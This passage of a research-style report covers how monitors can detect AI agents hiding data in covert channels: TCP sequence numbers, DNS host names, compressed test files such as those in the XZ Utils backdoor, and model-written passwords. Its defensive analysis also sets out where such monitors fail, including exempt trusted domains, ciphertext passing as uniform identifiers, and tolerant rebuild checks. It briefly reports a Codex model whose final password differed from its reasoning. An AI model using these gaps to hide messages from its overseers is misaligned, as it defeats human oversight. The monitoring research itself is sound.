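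Some tests need more traffic. OpenBSD's 15 non-repeating bits allow 32,768 values, and random data would eventually repeat one. Murdoch and Lewis say that checking for a repeat needs around 181 connections, the square root of 32,768. By the usual birthday calculation, the chance of a repeat by then is only about 39%, and it doesn't reach 99% until about 550 connections, so a warden who wants to be sure should wait longer than the paper suggests.

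Another test uses the hash that Linux includes in its sequence numbers. Two connections with the same addresses and ports, opened within the same five-minute period, have the same hash, so their sequence numbers should differ by exactly the number of microseconds between them. In experiments on a heavily loaded machine, such a pair occurred about once in every 1,000 connections to a fixed port.

### What the tests caught

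Covert_TCP, a program from 1997, wrote its data directly into the IP identifier or the sequence number. The resulting values do not match those generated by Linux or OpenBSD, and a warden can also check them for the statistical patterns of plain text.

Nushu, which Joanna Rutkowska presented in 2004, encrypted its data before putting it into the sequence number, so the field looked random. The slides for Murdoch and Lewis's talk *Covert channels in TCP/IP* plot Nushu's sequence numbers beside those of ordinary Linux traffic. The Linux numbers lie in a band about 28 million wide, less than 1% of the 4.3 billion possible values, because the top byte hardly changes over a short period. Nushu's numbers are scattered across almost the whole range.

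Nushu also reused the same stream of encryption bits whenever the same addresses and ports recurred. A warden could combine the two sequence numbers so that the encryption cancelled out, which gave exactly zero if Nushu had been idle both times. This happened about once in every 1,000 connections. Fixing this flaw would not have made Nushu undetectable, because its sequence numbers would still have lacked the structure that Linux produces.

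A third program, devcc, hides one bit per packet in the lowest bit of the timestamp. On a slow connection, this makes the low bits more random than those from a real clock. On a fast connection, a machine without devcc sends packets during almost every clock tick, so the ratio of different timestamps to ticks is very close to 1. With devcc running, the ratio falls to about 0.75.

The match between tests and programs is mostly predicted from source code, not measured on a live network. This is a strength here, because a machine that isn't hiding data should always pass the tests for its own operating system. False alarms should therefore be rare as long as the warden has identified the system correctly. (The clock test for Linux 2.2 also requires the warden's clock to be within eight seconds of the machine's.) Earlier researchers had trained a machine-learning classifier to find Covert_TCP.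 Murdoch and Lewis thought this unnecessary for fields whose generating code anyone can read, and noted that the classifier could learn only simple features.

### Too random for the field

Encrypted data failed these tests because it was too random. The fields normally contain several patterns, each added to prevent collisions or guessing. The simplest is OpenBSD's zero bit, which software without a covert channel always sets to zero. Ciphertext sets it to zero only half the time, a difference of one bit of relative entropy per connection, so it has about one chance in a million of passing after 20 connections. A stronger cipher makes no difference, since the weaker one's output already looked random.

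Murdoch and Lewis found that a sender can imitate real identifier generators closely enough that a passive warden without the secret key can't detect the channel.

This result limits how well a random appearance can hide data in an agent's identifiers. Ciphertext still fits a version-4 UUID perfectly, but a monitor can compare the timestamp in a version-7 UUID with the time in the request log, much as Murdoch and Lewis compared sequence numbers with the clock. To do so, the monitor has to know which software was supposed to produce the value. The patterns above come from the operating systems of 2005, so a monitor today would have to read current code.

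### Data in host names

People choose some of the names of computers on the internet, and thousands of programs generate the rest. A warden therefore has no single piece of source code to consult and has to learn from traffic what names without hidden messages look like.

The domain name system (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses. When a computer looks up a name, the request normally passes through a server on its own network to the server responsible for the domain. Whoever runs the domain can therefore see the names that other people look up in it, and those names can contain data. Networks seldom block DNS because almost everything depends on it. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (Ozery, Nadler and Shabtai, 2023) describes malware that leaked the details of 56 million credit cards from Home Depot through host names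 over six months.

A full host name can have up to 255 characters. If 200 of them were freely chosen letters and digits, one name could carry about 1,030 bits, more than eight times as much as a version-4 UUID. Names that carry a lot of data tend to be long, and a leak requires many of them under one domain. Most detectors therefore measure the length of each name, the number of queries to each domain, and character entropy, which is the entropy formula applied to the characters within one name. A name made of one repeated letter scores zero, and a name of 16 different characters scores four bits per character.

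Such features work almost perfectly on laboratory traffic. In *UFU-Do53-EXF and UFU-DoH-EXF*, Borges and Miani (2026) trained standard classifiers on 29 of them. The best one missed two of 107,778 leaking queries and raised no false alarms on 962,436 benign ones. But the benign queries came from a list of popular websites and the leaks all came from one tool, dnscat2, so the classifier may not have learned much about leaks in general. Borges and Miani warn that the result does not guarantee similar performance elsewhere.

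Real traffic gives a better idea of the error rates. Tomić, Cvetanović and Tadić (2026), in *Improving DNS Exfiltration Detection via Transformer Pretraining*, used one day of queries from a national internet provider in Serbia, with leaks from known tools added. They trained a small language model that reads names character by character, first to fill in missing characters in names from the provider's traffic, and then to separate leaks from legitimate names. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.3% of the leaking names in the test.

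A comparison model trained without the first stage caught 98.5%, and one whose first stage used names from a web crawl instead of the provider's own traffic caught 98.0%. Using the wrong kind of legitimate names in the first stage was therefore slightly worse than skipping it. The provider's names averaged 34 characters and the crawl's averaged 22, and only 2.6% of distinct names appeared in both collections. A monitor for agents would probably also need a baseline from the systems it watches.

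*Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (Ruffing, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares names with one another instead of scoring each one alone. Ordinary names under one domain tend to resemble each other, while names that carry data keep changing. The detector takes 20 queries to the same domain, measures the similarity of each pair of names, and classifies the whole group. Across six test sets, it wrongly flagged an average of 0.2% of benign groups. In a set of modified malware, it missed 103 of 1,460 malicious groups, or 7%. Most of these misses came from one idle program that kept sending the same query. Repeating a name conveys very little through the name itself, so these misses matter more for finding infected machines than for detecting stolen data.

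Both studies took their benign names from the same published record of the Serbian provider's traffic, so they are not fully independent.

Ozery and colleagues had a much larger collection, from companies whose traffic a content-delivery provider monitors. They added simulated leaks to 1,300 machines in a sample of nearly 130,000 and tested several detectors, including an earlier one that scores each query by length, character entropy and similar features. With a false-alarm rate of 1% of machines, this detector found at least 98% of the leaking ones. With a rate of one in 100,000, it still found 96% of the machines running a fast tunnelling tool, but none of those imitating two slower malware programs. The stricter setting matters in practice because a 1% rate would have produced more than 40,000 false alerts a week on the network the data came from.

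### Innocent names that look like leaks

Many innocent programs put opaque data into host names. An antivirus program may look up a name containing the fingerprint of a suspicious file so that the vendor's server can report whether the file is dangerous. Content-delivery networks, which serve copies of websites from many locations, constantly generate new names, and Ruffing and colleagues found that these varied as much as the names in some malicious traffic.

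*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) reports how common long names are in DNS queries. Computers at a US national laboratory made 35 million queries in one day, and in 76,523 of them the part of the name before the registered domain was at least 100 characters long. The paper's examples of long, unreadable names include lookups for the music service Spotify, a backup program's licence server and the antivirus company Sophos.

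Character entropy doesn't distinguish the file fingerprints that antivirus software sends in DNS names from stolen data. Both a fingerprint and an encrypted password look random and can get the same score. Ozery and colleagues tried using entropy to measure how much information a name carries and got worse results than from counting its characters. An alarm about the antivirus software is in one sense correct, because the program does send data out through DNS. The traffic is innocent because the company installed the program and trusts the recipient, but neither fact appears in the name.

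Real leaks are also rare, so even a very low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Ozery and colleagues ran their own detector, which adds up the length of all the different names sent to each domain, on two weeks of queries from 753 organisations. It raised 17 alerts, 15 of them false. The other two were a security company's simulated attack and a commercial service that tunnels internet traffic through DNS. The length-and-entropy detector raised 21 alerts, 20 of them false.

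The usual remedy is a list of trusted domains. Ozery and colleagues exempt popular domains and any that their detector flags during an initial period that they assume is free of attacks. This sharply reduces alerts, but the monitor then ignores all traffic to those domains. If an agent mostly communicates with a few well-known services, such a list could exempt most of its traffic.

### Limiting the amount instead

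Paxson and colleagues set an upper limit on the information that DNS queries could carry out of a network, instead of trying to recognise suspicious names. For each machine and each domain, their procedure takes a day's queries, compresses the names with three standard programs, and keeps the smallest result. It does the same for the timing and the type of the queries, then adds the three figures. Because the compression is lossless, the total is an upper limit on what the queries could have conveyed. In tests with known leaks, this limit was 5 to 11% above the true amount.

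This also works on encrypted data, because compression cannot shrink ciphertext and all of it counts towards the limit. With a limit of 4 kilobytes a day for each machine and domain, analysts had one or two new domains to investigate per week. At the national laboratory, the procedure flagged 433 domains in 2,565 days of records. Two were real tunnels, which staff had set up to get free internet access at Wi-Fi hotspots.

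Four kilobytes can still hold many small secrets, such as 128 encryption keys of 256 bits each. At one site, lowering the limit to 256 bytes would have given analysts about 50 times as many domains to check.

All five DNS studies used leaks from malware, tunnelling tools or the researchers' own test programs, not from AI agents, so their error rates may not carry over to names that an agent chooses. A monitor could use similar methods to check the names of an agent's files. If the tool that normally names temporary files always uses eight lowercase letters and digits, a capital letter or a ninth character means that something else chose the name. An encrypted message written in eight lowercase letters and digits would still pass. Some programs name a file after a hash of its contents, so the monitor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the name.

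A daily limit is harder to apply to an agent because its normal output contains so much randomness. At one request per second, version-4 UUIDs alone would exceed 4 kilobytes in about four and a half minutes, even if the agent hid nothing. The limit becomes practical if the platform generates the identifiers, because the monitor can then leave them out of the count.

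## Compressed files and the XZ Utils backdoor

A compressed file can hold far more hidden data than an identifier or a host name, and it looks like noise to a reviewer who opens it. In February 2024 an attacker used such files to hide a backdoor (a secret way into other people's computers) in XZ Utils, a free set of compression programs used on most Linux systems. The attacker was human, and the files carried program code rather than messages between agents, so the case is a test of how well people audit opaque files, not of what AI can do.

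### Test files that nobody could read

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how the attacker gained the project's trust. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and became a diligent contributor. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's files directly.

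On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several files to a folder of test data. A compression library needs valid files to check that it unpacks them correctly and damaged files to check that it handles errors. Two of the new files contained the hidden code, one labelled in its file name as corrupt and the other as a good, large compressed file.

A note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the test files by hand in a hex editor, a program for changing individual bytes. This meant there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Reviewers expected unreadable files in this folder and had no instructions for recreating them to check their contents. They would also have expected the supposedly corrupt file to fail to unpack, so a failure would not have made them suspicious.

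A script in the release archives extracted the code when Linux distributions built the software. The altered library could then let the attacker use SSH, the standard tool for remote logins, to run commands on a machine without logging in.

Two weeks later, the hidden code was causing errors in Valgrind, a program that checks how software uses memory, and Jia Tan replaced both files. Jia Tan gave a reason that sounded like good practice: the originals came from random data on Jia Tan's own machine, whereas the new ones used a constant seed so that others could reproduce them. But a seed helps a reviewer only if the program that used it is also available, and the project had no such program.

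### Slow logins

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. A refused login that had taken 0.299 seconds took 0.807 seconds with the new library. Freund had also seen the Valgrind errors. He first suspected Debian's own package, but traced the fault to the original project and published the finding on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then, the affected versions were mostly limited to pre-release editions of Linux distributions.

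Version 5.6.0 used the files as tests. Its test script tries to decompress every file of this kind in the folder, but passing that test did not show what else the files contained. Freund wrote that this version did not use the files for tests, which Collin corrected in his later review of the project's changes, published by Tukaani, the group behind XZ Utils.

The backdoor was discovered because its code slowed logins when it ran. A hidden message does not need to run, so a monitor checking an agent's files cannot count on a similar clue.

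Looking for suspicious changes in the finished program has the same limit, because it can only find hidden code that changes the program. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) compares the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, summarised the differences and then judged whether they were malicious. GPT-5 recognised the attack from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini recognised it from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes harmless when using its own. This is only one case, and descriptions of the backdoor may have been in the models' training data, since it had been public for over a year.

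### What randomness tests measure

A reviewer might try to identify suspicious files with statistical tests for randomness. The best-known set is NIST's SP 800-22, which has 15 tests for judging random number generators. Each test checks for one kind of departure from randomness.

The frequency test checks whether ones and zeros are about equally common. For a string of n bits, it calculates

s = |ones − zeros| / √n

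The 16-bit string 1101011011101101 has 11 ones and 5 zeros, so s is 6/4, or 1.5. Among long random strings, about 13% have an s of at least 1.5. Testers usually reject a string only if fewer than 1% of random strings would give so extreme a result, which means an s above about 2.58, so this one passes. (The approximation is rough for 16 bits, where the exact figure is 21%. In practice the test needs at least 100 bits.)

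The string 0101010101010101 does even better. Its s is zero, although anyone can predict the next bit. Another test in the suite would catch this by counting runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same digit. The string has 16 runs, while a random string of that length has 8.5 on average. But passing all 15 tests shows only that a file lacks the patterns they check for. The binary digits of π, for example, pass such tests even though anyone can calculate them.

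Random data therefore passes nearly every time, and so does encrypted data, which looks uniform to anyone without the key. Compressed data can also pass, because a compressor saves space by removing patterns, which leaves few for the tests to detect.

De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*, compared the entropy of compressed and encrypted data. They calculated the entropy of the byte values in 2-kilobyte fragments, which can be at most eight bits per byte. The entropy ranges of zip and rar archives, JPEG images and MP3 audio overlapped with that of encrypted data. Only PNG images, among the formats they plotted, were clearly distinct from encrypted data.

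They then trained a neural network to tell compressed fragments from encrypted ones by how often each byte value occurs. Its accuracy rose from about 82% on fragments of 512 bytes to about 92% on fragments of 8 kilobytes. The NIST suite came close to the network's accuracy only at the largest size. These figures exclude the xz format, for which every method failed on small fragments. Even a network trained specifically on xz did no better than chance on fragments of up to 2 kilobytes, and reached about 70% at 8 kilobytes.

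At 92% accuracy, a monitor that checks 1,000 innocent compressed fragments will wrongly flag about 80 of them if its errors fall equally on both kinds of data. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against relying on any single method for automatic security decisions. Whole files are easier to identify than fragments, because software can read their headers and try to unpack them. But even a perfect classifier would not have exposed the XZ files, because it could only have confirmed that they held compressed data, as their names suggested.

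### Regenerating a file from its source

After the attack, rra (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN.net, proposed in *A few relevant quotes* asking contributors how they had made their test files. The contributor would supply the script, and a reviewer would run it and check that the result matched the submitted file. Collin now seems to expect something similar. The review explains that one harmless change, made to prepare for the bad test files, stays in the code in case somebody adds "proper files along with a generator program".

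Regenerating test files greatly reduces the room for hidden data. A 10-kilobyte test file could in principle carry 80,000 bits. If a readable program produces the whole file from a 32-bit seed, the choice of seed can carry at most 32 bits, and any other hidden data must be in the program, where a reviewer might see it. This method doesn't work for files that really were made by hand. A project can replace those with generated files, but it may lose a test for a rare kind of damage that nobody knows how to produce automatically.

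### Comparing the release with the repository

The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the project's public repository, where developers review changes. Comparing the two would have revealed the script, but Cox points out that packaging legitimately adds many generated scripts of this type, so an extra one was not suspicious in itself. The two test files were the same in both places, so comparing them would have shown no difference.

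Some distributions responded by avoiding the archives. Arch Linux switched to building XZ from the repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku did so two days later. Collin decided to put fewer generated files into future archives, which leaves fewer differences to explain when somebody compares an archive with the repository. According to the XZ Utils release notes (2026), version 5.6.2 removed the backdoor in May 2024. It also dropped a feature that the backdoor had relied on, but only because the feature's small speed gain did not justify its complexity. The malicious test files remain in the repository's history because they are harmless without the script, according to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* page.

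Other packages have the same gap between what developers review and what users download. The Hacker News' *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) reports that a package for the Rust programming language included the malicious test files in its published version but not in its GitHub archives.

Checking for such gaps on a large scale takes specialised tools. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised a Chinese Academy of Sciences team's study of 2,984 popular Python packages. The usual method, which relies on version labels, matched 85% of packages to the right point in their repository's history. For the rest, an auditor would have had to examine more than 10 million changes. The team's tool, VCAligner, compares the files themselves and cut that total to under 65,000. For Debian, Lucas Nussbaum has launched Debaudit, a service that checks whether source packages match their origins, according to longform.social.

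### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build always turns the same source code into the same program, bit for bit. Independent parties can then rebuild a program and agree on whether anybody tampered with it along the way. In Debian's system, the original build records the tools and settings it used. Another machine recreates those conditions, builds the program again and compares the results.

Small details such as a build date or a time zone can keep two builds from matching. In February 2026 a developer noticed that the sound files in GNOME Clocks, a clock program for Linux, had different serial numbers in different builds. Switching to another audio encoder fixed this. The serial number in this format has 32 bits, so each file could have carried a 32-bit hidden message. Developers remove such variations to make tampering visible, which also closes covert channels.

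In May 2026 Debian began blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and updates that make an existing package unreproducible (Debian, *bits from the release team*, 2026). Progress elsewhere is uneven. The figures below come from the project's Reproducible Builds test pages, Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, and studies that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in February and July.

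| Software | What was rebuilt | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 14, test builds | About 38,200 packages | 95.4% |
| Debian 14, published packages | Packages in the testing version, May 2026 | Over 98% |
| Nix, a package system | More than 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| F-Droid, an Android app store | 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible | 94% of the 83% that still built |
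| Python packages | Popular releases, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images, which bundle a program with its surroundings | Those that built, from a sample of 2,000 projects | 2.7% |

An agent that writes software will probably produce Python packages and Docker images more often than Debian packages, so the low figures matter most here. When more than 80% of legitimate packages fail to match, a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering. The F-Droid result also shows that a monitor should rebuild promptly, since most failed builds were missing a dependency.

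For Python, the tool daleq4py ignores differences that do not affect how a package works. It accepts 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that start from equivalent source code. This is a sensible way to look for malware, but the ignored differences could contain a hidden message. A monitor meant to block hidden messages should forward the rebuilt copy and discard the original.

Reproducible builds would probably not have stopped the XZ attack, because a second machine starting from the same source archive would have run the same script and produced the same backdoored library. (Jia Tan's second patch, in 2021, had fixed an apparent reproducibility problem.) A newer method by Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus has the same weakness. It runs the compiler inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of its work, so others don't have to recreate the build, but the proof shows only that the program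 came from the stated source.

### Recompressing with a fixed tool

An agent's zip file usually has no source code, but a monitor can still put it into canonical form by repacking the contents with one fixed tool.

An archive of 20 files can list them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, enough to carry up to 61 bits. Zip archives record when each file last changed, in steps of two seconds. If any time within a day would look normal, the 20 times can carry up to 308 more bits. The compressor can encode the same contents in many ways, and some formats tolerate extra bytes after the end of the data. To remove these choices, the monitor has to use a fixed order, fixed times and fixed compression settings, and discard any extra bytes.

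The monitor also has to keep the version of the compression tool fixed. Collin's review mentions a test in XZ Utils that will fail if developers change the compressor too much, because the same input will then give different output. A monitor that only compares the agent's file with its own compressed copy could therefore mistake the effect of a software update for a hidden message. A monitor that sends its own copy onwards avoids this problem, although any signature or fingerprint the agent made for the original file will no longer match.

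Recompression does not change the contents, so it would not have removed the code from the valid XZ test file. The monitor also cannot recompress a file that is meant to be corrupt. If the sales records are in an Excel workbook, the monitor has to unpack and repack the workbook as well as the archive, because Excel compresses its files internally. An encrypted file inside the archive stops the process unless the monitor has the key.

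## Passwords and random strings written by language models

A random string has no contents to unpack, and usually no source from which to rebuild it, so a monitor can't check it the way it checks a compressed file. What matters more is how the string came about. An agent that needs a password can run a command that asks the operating system for random bytes. Alternatively, the language model can write the password itself, one token at a time. (A token is the unit of text a model works with, often a word or part of one, and within a password often a single character.)

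When a language model writes a password, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate program called the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The password is therefore partly random, but the model's habits make some characters more likely than others. A proper password generator gives every character the same chance, though its passwords look much like the model's to a reader.

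### Fifty passwords from each model

*Vibe Password Generation*, published by the AI security company Irregular in February 2026, tested the difference. Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password." to each of three models 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The request did not specify a length, but most of Claude's answers had 16 characters. The temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, was 0.7. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts had chosen that value, and the testers did not notice at first.

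Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 different passwords in 50 runs, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. GPT-5.2 usually suggested several passwords per reply, 135 in all. In Irregular's list of the first password from each reply, only one appears twice, but 44 of the 50 begin with a lowercase `v`, 25 of them with `vQ`. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password, but 41 of its 50 begin with `K` or `k`.

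No password from Claude contained the same character twice. Only about 16% of truly random 16-character passwords drawn from 70 characters have no repeats, so this pattern is evidence against randomness, even though it may look random.

Changing the temperature did not help much. Claude's most common password came up in all ten runs at temperature zero, and still came up in two of ten at 1.0, the highest value Claude accepts.

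### 27 bits instead of 98

Ordinary password-strength meters estimate that one of Claude's passwords has about 100 bits of entropy, because they calculate strength from its length and mix of characters. Irregular made two estimates of its own, each for a different model.

It estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords from the frequency of each character at each position. A random choice among 70 characters has 6.13 bits of entropy, but Claude's first character had only 2.08, because more than half of its passwords began with G. The total for all 16 positions was about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random password.

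GPT-5.2's API returns the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, which Irregular used to estimate the entropy of the model's passwords. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with about 120 for a random password of the same length. The 15th character of the model's password had a 99.7% chance of being "2".

Both figures are rough. The estimate for GPT-5.2 is based on a single password. The one for Claude comes from a small sample and treats the positions as independent, although each character depends on those before it. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. An attacker who tried only Claude's most common password would have been right 36% of the time.

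If Irregular's estimate is right, a sender whose passwords must follow Claude's usual pattern can hide at most about 27 bits in each. The limit rises to 98 bits if the passwords are meant to look like the output of a proper random generator.

### What coding agents did

Irregular found that coding agents often write passwords themselves, even though they can run commands and could get a secure password from a standard tool such as `openssl rand`. Claude Code with the Opus 4.5 model typically wrote the password itself, and in one run the model reasoned that such a simple request needed no tools. With Opus 4.6, it typically used a tool when the prompt said "Please generate a password" but wrote the password itself when the prompt said "Please suggest a password". Google's Gemini-CLI behaved the same way. OpenAI's Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote the password itself.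 In one case with an earlier Codex model, the password in the final answer differed from the one in the model's reasoning.

The wording of larger tasks also mattered. Some agents generated secure passwords when the user asked for "a secure MariaDB server", but wrote the passwords themselves when the user asked for a MariaDB server and then for a root account on it. The user may never see such a password, because the agent puts it in a configuration file. Irregular gives examples of these behaviours but does not report how often they occur.

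### Tests of uniformity

Academic studies have found the same weakness in simpler tasks with larger samples. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked two Gemini and two Qwen models for one random value at a time, 1,024 times. The targets were a whole number from 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and a value from the normal distribution (the bell curve). All four models failed all three tests. The best result came from Gemini 3.0 Pro on the normal distribution, where a correct source would have about a 10⁻⁴² chance of deviating that far. For whole numbers, the chance was 10⁻²³⁵ or less.

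Telling models the right strategy did not make their choices unpredictable. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a guard who inspects one of four servers and must choose each equally often, so that an attacker can't predict the choice. If the guard chooses evenly, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who had learned Gemini 3.1 Pro's pattern of choices would succeed 99.9% of the time.

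*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested strings that look more like an agent's identifiers. Six models each wrote five batches of 200 random strings, each 16 characters long and drawn from 95 permitted characters. The researchers measured how evenly the models used those characters with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest gap between the observed and even distributions when the characters' shares are added up in a fixed order. A source that picks every character with equal probability would score about 0.02 on a batch of this size.

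| Model | Different characters used, out of 95 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 0.118 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 0.121 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 29 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 58 | 0.158 |
| Grok-4.20 | 82 | 0.197 |

Every model failed the test, with p below 0.001. Like the frequency test in NIST's suite, the test only counts characters, so it would miss a model that used all 95 characters equally often but always in the same order.

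*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that most of its models came close to uniform when they generated random four-digit PINs. However, with 10,000 possible PINs, even a biased model may seldom repeat itself, much as Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a password in 50 runs. The same study found that Kimi-K2.5 picked numbers from −10 to 10 almost evenly when the request was in English but always gave the same number when it was in Chinese. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested a broader set of 15 distributions. According to Guo and colleagues, 10 of its 11 models failed on all 15 when they generated each value in a separate request.

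### Why training makes the choices uneven

A model first learns to predict text written by people, who have habits when they make up random numbers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people asked to name a digit said 7. Developers then train this base model to follow instructions, which mostly means giving the one answer a user would consider best. This works for most questions, but a request for a random number has no best answer.

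Instruction training accounts for much of the bias. Ansari calculated the exact probability of each number for 15 base models and their instruction-trained versions. In all 15 pairs, the trained version's distribution was less even. For numbers from 1 to 30, 13.5% of the probability in the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution even. In the trained version this share was 96.6%, with virtually all the probability on 17. The sampler contributed little, as a common setting that discards the least likely tokens typically added only 3.5 percentage points to this share.

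The bias seems to come from the kind of training a model receives rather than the amount. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports two tests of this. In OLMo-2, whose developers have published every stage of its training, the average error rose at each stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.44 at the end. Among three versions of Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 in the base model, 0.17 after further training on code and other ordinary text, and 0.54 after instruction training.

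Forbidding a model's favourite number doesn't remove its bias. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When Jang and colleagues told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of requests.

Instruction training also makes models avoid repeats. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 write sequences of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences most often contained three repeats, as did the base model's, but those from every instruction-trained version most often contained none. Claude's passwords without repeated characters fit this pattern.

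### Comparing two explanations for a string

A monitor who knows a model's tendencies can calculate how likely the model was to write a given string and compare that with the probability under a uniform generator. Gu and colleagues reported the probabilities when OLMo3-7B-Think picks a digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The model assigns 69.39% to 3 and 15.48% to 7, but only 0.22% to 9, 0.07% to 6 and 0.02% to 1. Its base version assigns no digit more than 13.6%.

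Suppose an agent running this model needs three random digits and obtains each separately. If the model wrote them, the chance of 3, 7, 3 is 0.6939 × 0.1548 × 0.6939, or about 7.5%. A uniform generator has a 0.1% chance of producing any particular three-digit sequence.

| Digits | Chance if the model wrote them | Chance from a uniform generator | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 3 | 7.5% | 0.1% | The model, by 75 to 1 |
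| 6, 1, 9 | 0.00000003% | 0.1% | The generator, by about 3 million to 1 |

The model's digit has an entropy of about 1.46 bits, compared with 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) for a uniform digit. The difference of 1.87 bits is the relative entropy, the measure Cachin used for hidden messages. Ten digits written by the model would give, on average, about 19 bits of evidence against a uniform source, or odds of roughly 400,000 to 1.

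To find the probability of a longer string, the monitor multiplies together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. An operator who runs the model can get these probabilities directly, while an outsider usually has to estimate them from samples.

The comparison can show that the model probably did not write the digits in its usual way. It cannot show whether they came from a random number generator or are ciphertext, because ciphertext is as uniform as a generator's output.

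### Random values computed in reasoning

All this assumes that a model writes a string directly. A stronger model might instead calculate good pseudorandom values in its reasoning, and its strings would then look like the output of a pseudorandom generator.

There is decent evidence that a model can choose among a few options with close to the intended probabilities if it first writes a random string. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write such a string and then derive their choice from it by simple arithmetic. Across five models and five tasks, with two to nine options, this cut the distance from the target distribution by more than 80% in 20 of 25 comparisons. One model got slightly worse at tossing a fair coin. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error shrinks as the string gets longer, even if its characters are biased and depend on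 one another.

Arithmetic can spread out the randomness in a string, but it can't add any. A fair choice among nine options needs only 3.2 bits, which even a 16-character string with little randomness can supply. A version-4 UUID needs 122 random bits. GPT-5.2's password averaged about one bit per character, and at that rate a model would need a string of more than 100 characters to produce one UUID. It would also have to do the calculation without mistakes.

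Results are weaker when the task requires more than a choice from a short list. Guo and colleagues asked five models to draw decimals from five distributions. Their method compares two strings written by the model, which cancels some of the bias. It yields at most 16 bits. Its average error was small enough to pass a standard test in 12 of 25 cases, none of them with Claude Opus 4.6. They warn against using it for keys or security tokens.

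Gu and colleagues gave models the code of a simple pseudorandom generator and a seed, and had them work out its output without running it. Qwen3-8B got more than 97% of the values right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 92%. But when the models had to pick the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so the old bias returned. Newer models may well calculate more reliably, but they would still need a source of randomness for the seed.

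The objection therefore holds for small choices but is unproven for long strings. It matters little in practice if the agent can run commands, because a single command can generate as many uniform bits as the agent needs. A monitor has to expect uniform-looking strings whether or not the objection holds for long strings.

### Checking strings against the log

Language models have habits in writing passwords that simple software can recognise. The security company GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and built statistical profiles of which character tends to follow which. On new passwords, these profiles identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. GitGuardian then applied the profiles to 34 million passwords that people and programs had posted on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and classified 28,000 as written by a model. That is less than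 0.1% of the total, so even a very low false-positive rate could account for many of them.

A monitor needs a profile of the exact set-up it watches. GitGuardian reports that passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter, whereas more than half of those in Irregular's test began with a capital G. Different prompts or settings may explain this. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences can be detected in a model's output. The researchers asked 25 models, in 237 configurations, for random sequences of two symbols. The configurations differed in temperature, standing instructions or numerical precision. From 32 sequences, the researchers' software identified the right configuration 77% of the time.

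It was much worse at recognising configurations that were new to it. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41% of the new ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. An unusual string may therefore just mean that somebody has edited the agent's instructions.

The profile is most useful together with the agent's log. If the log contains a call to a random generator, the monitor can check that the agent used exactly the value it received. If it doesn't, the string should match the model's usual patterns. If a password looks uniformly random but the log shows no generator call, it needs an explanation, because neither ordinary source would have produced it. It could be an encrypted message or a password the agent copied from a file.

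A call to a random number generator doesn't prove that a string is random either. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the programs called a standard random function without setting a seed, and the test environment apparently supplied a fixed one. Every run gave the same results until the researchers told the models to use the current time as the seed. So the record should include the seed or show that the bits came from the operating system. It should also list every call, since an agent that draws many values can choose among them.

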